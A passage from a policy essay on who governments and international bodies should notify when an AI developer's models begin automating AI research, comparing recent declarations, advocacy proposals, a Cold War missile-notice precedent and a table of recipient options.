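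This last proposal comes closest to an international response to research automation. If the institution chose automated research as one of its thresholds, the proposal would cover a model that crossed it even if nothing had gone wrong. But someone would first have to notify the institution, and the call does not specify whether the company or its home government would have that duty. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories, so the institution might have no right to information about most of the models that mattered.

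Some of the companies signed a second declaration, from a meeting in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, that signed on November 9. They agreed that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone, and that incident reporting needed immediate results. They also promised to publish their model evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. That exception could easily cover test results showing how well a private model did AI research.

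The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants governments to go further. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) calls the proposed institution an excellent first step but asks for binding oversight and immediate limits on self-improving AI. He also wants governments to invest in verification hardware for a future agreement that includes both China and the United States. If such limits were in force, other states would need an international notice to check compliance. Without limits, they might learn from it only that they were falling behind.

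Chan and colleagues propose a smaller step: states would share information about incidents and develop norms for reporting early-warning signs. IFP would use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. It would also have countries with national AI institutes work together to manage the risks of automated research. But IFP also wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, which it says would give the United States more time and leverage. Beijing might hesitate to share early warnings with a government trying to widen its lead over China.

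Rival states have shared sensitive warnings before. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range missiles, including the planned date and the launch and impact areas. The notices did not reveal how the missiles worked. A message about research automation could be similarly brief, giving the date the threshold was crossed, a range for the pace of progress, the safeguards in place and someone to call. The main difference is that satellites and radar could detect an unannounced missile launch, whereas nobody can yet detect automated research in the same way.

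### Who should receive the notice?

A law could require notice to the home country's executive branch alone, to legislators or several agencies as well, or to an international body. The table compares these choices.

| Recipient | Secrecy | Speed | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home executive alone | Best, if few officials see the notice | Fastest, if officials already have legal powers | Weakest, because the people who could exploit the lead also control the information |
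| Legislature or several agencies as well | More readers and more places to steal it from | No slower if everyone receives it at once; new legislation takes months | Better, because opponents can compare how officials treat each company |
| International body | Weakest, especially if rivals are members | Slowest; the body does not exist yet and its members would have to agree on a response | Could stop one government from hiding a lead, but only if the leading AI powers join |

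The executive needs the full notice because nobody else could respond within days. Sending it at the same time to a small group of legislators from both parties would add some risk of a leak but no delay, and a check on the president seems worth that risk. This check is strongest when the opposing party controls the legislature, as Democrats will in the next Congress. When one party controls both branches, it becomes more important to notify the minority party's leaders and publish a summary.

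An independent agency could add a further check, but only if the president could not easily replace its leaders or order it to stay silent. Two offices that both answer to the president might catch each other's technical mistakes but be unable to resist a political order. State agencies such as DIGIT would be more independent of Washington, but they have less access to classified information and fewer people who could judge whether a foreign state might react.

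Notifying only an international body would work poorly today, because its members could not keep the notice secret from rivals or order the company to do anything. The home government could still send the body a short version after checking the facts and securing the model. But it might delay or soften that version to protect its lead, so other states would want an independent way to learn the facts.

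If the European Union's AI Act covers private models, a US developer that uses such a model in Europe already has to report directly to the EU's AI Office, even if the US government objects. European officials would then have their own account of how the company was using AI to build AI, so a US president could not keep the matter secret simply by telling the company and American officials to say nothing.
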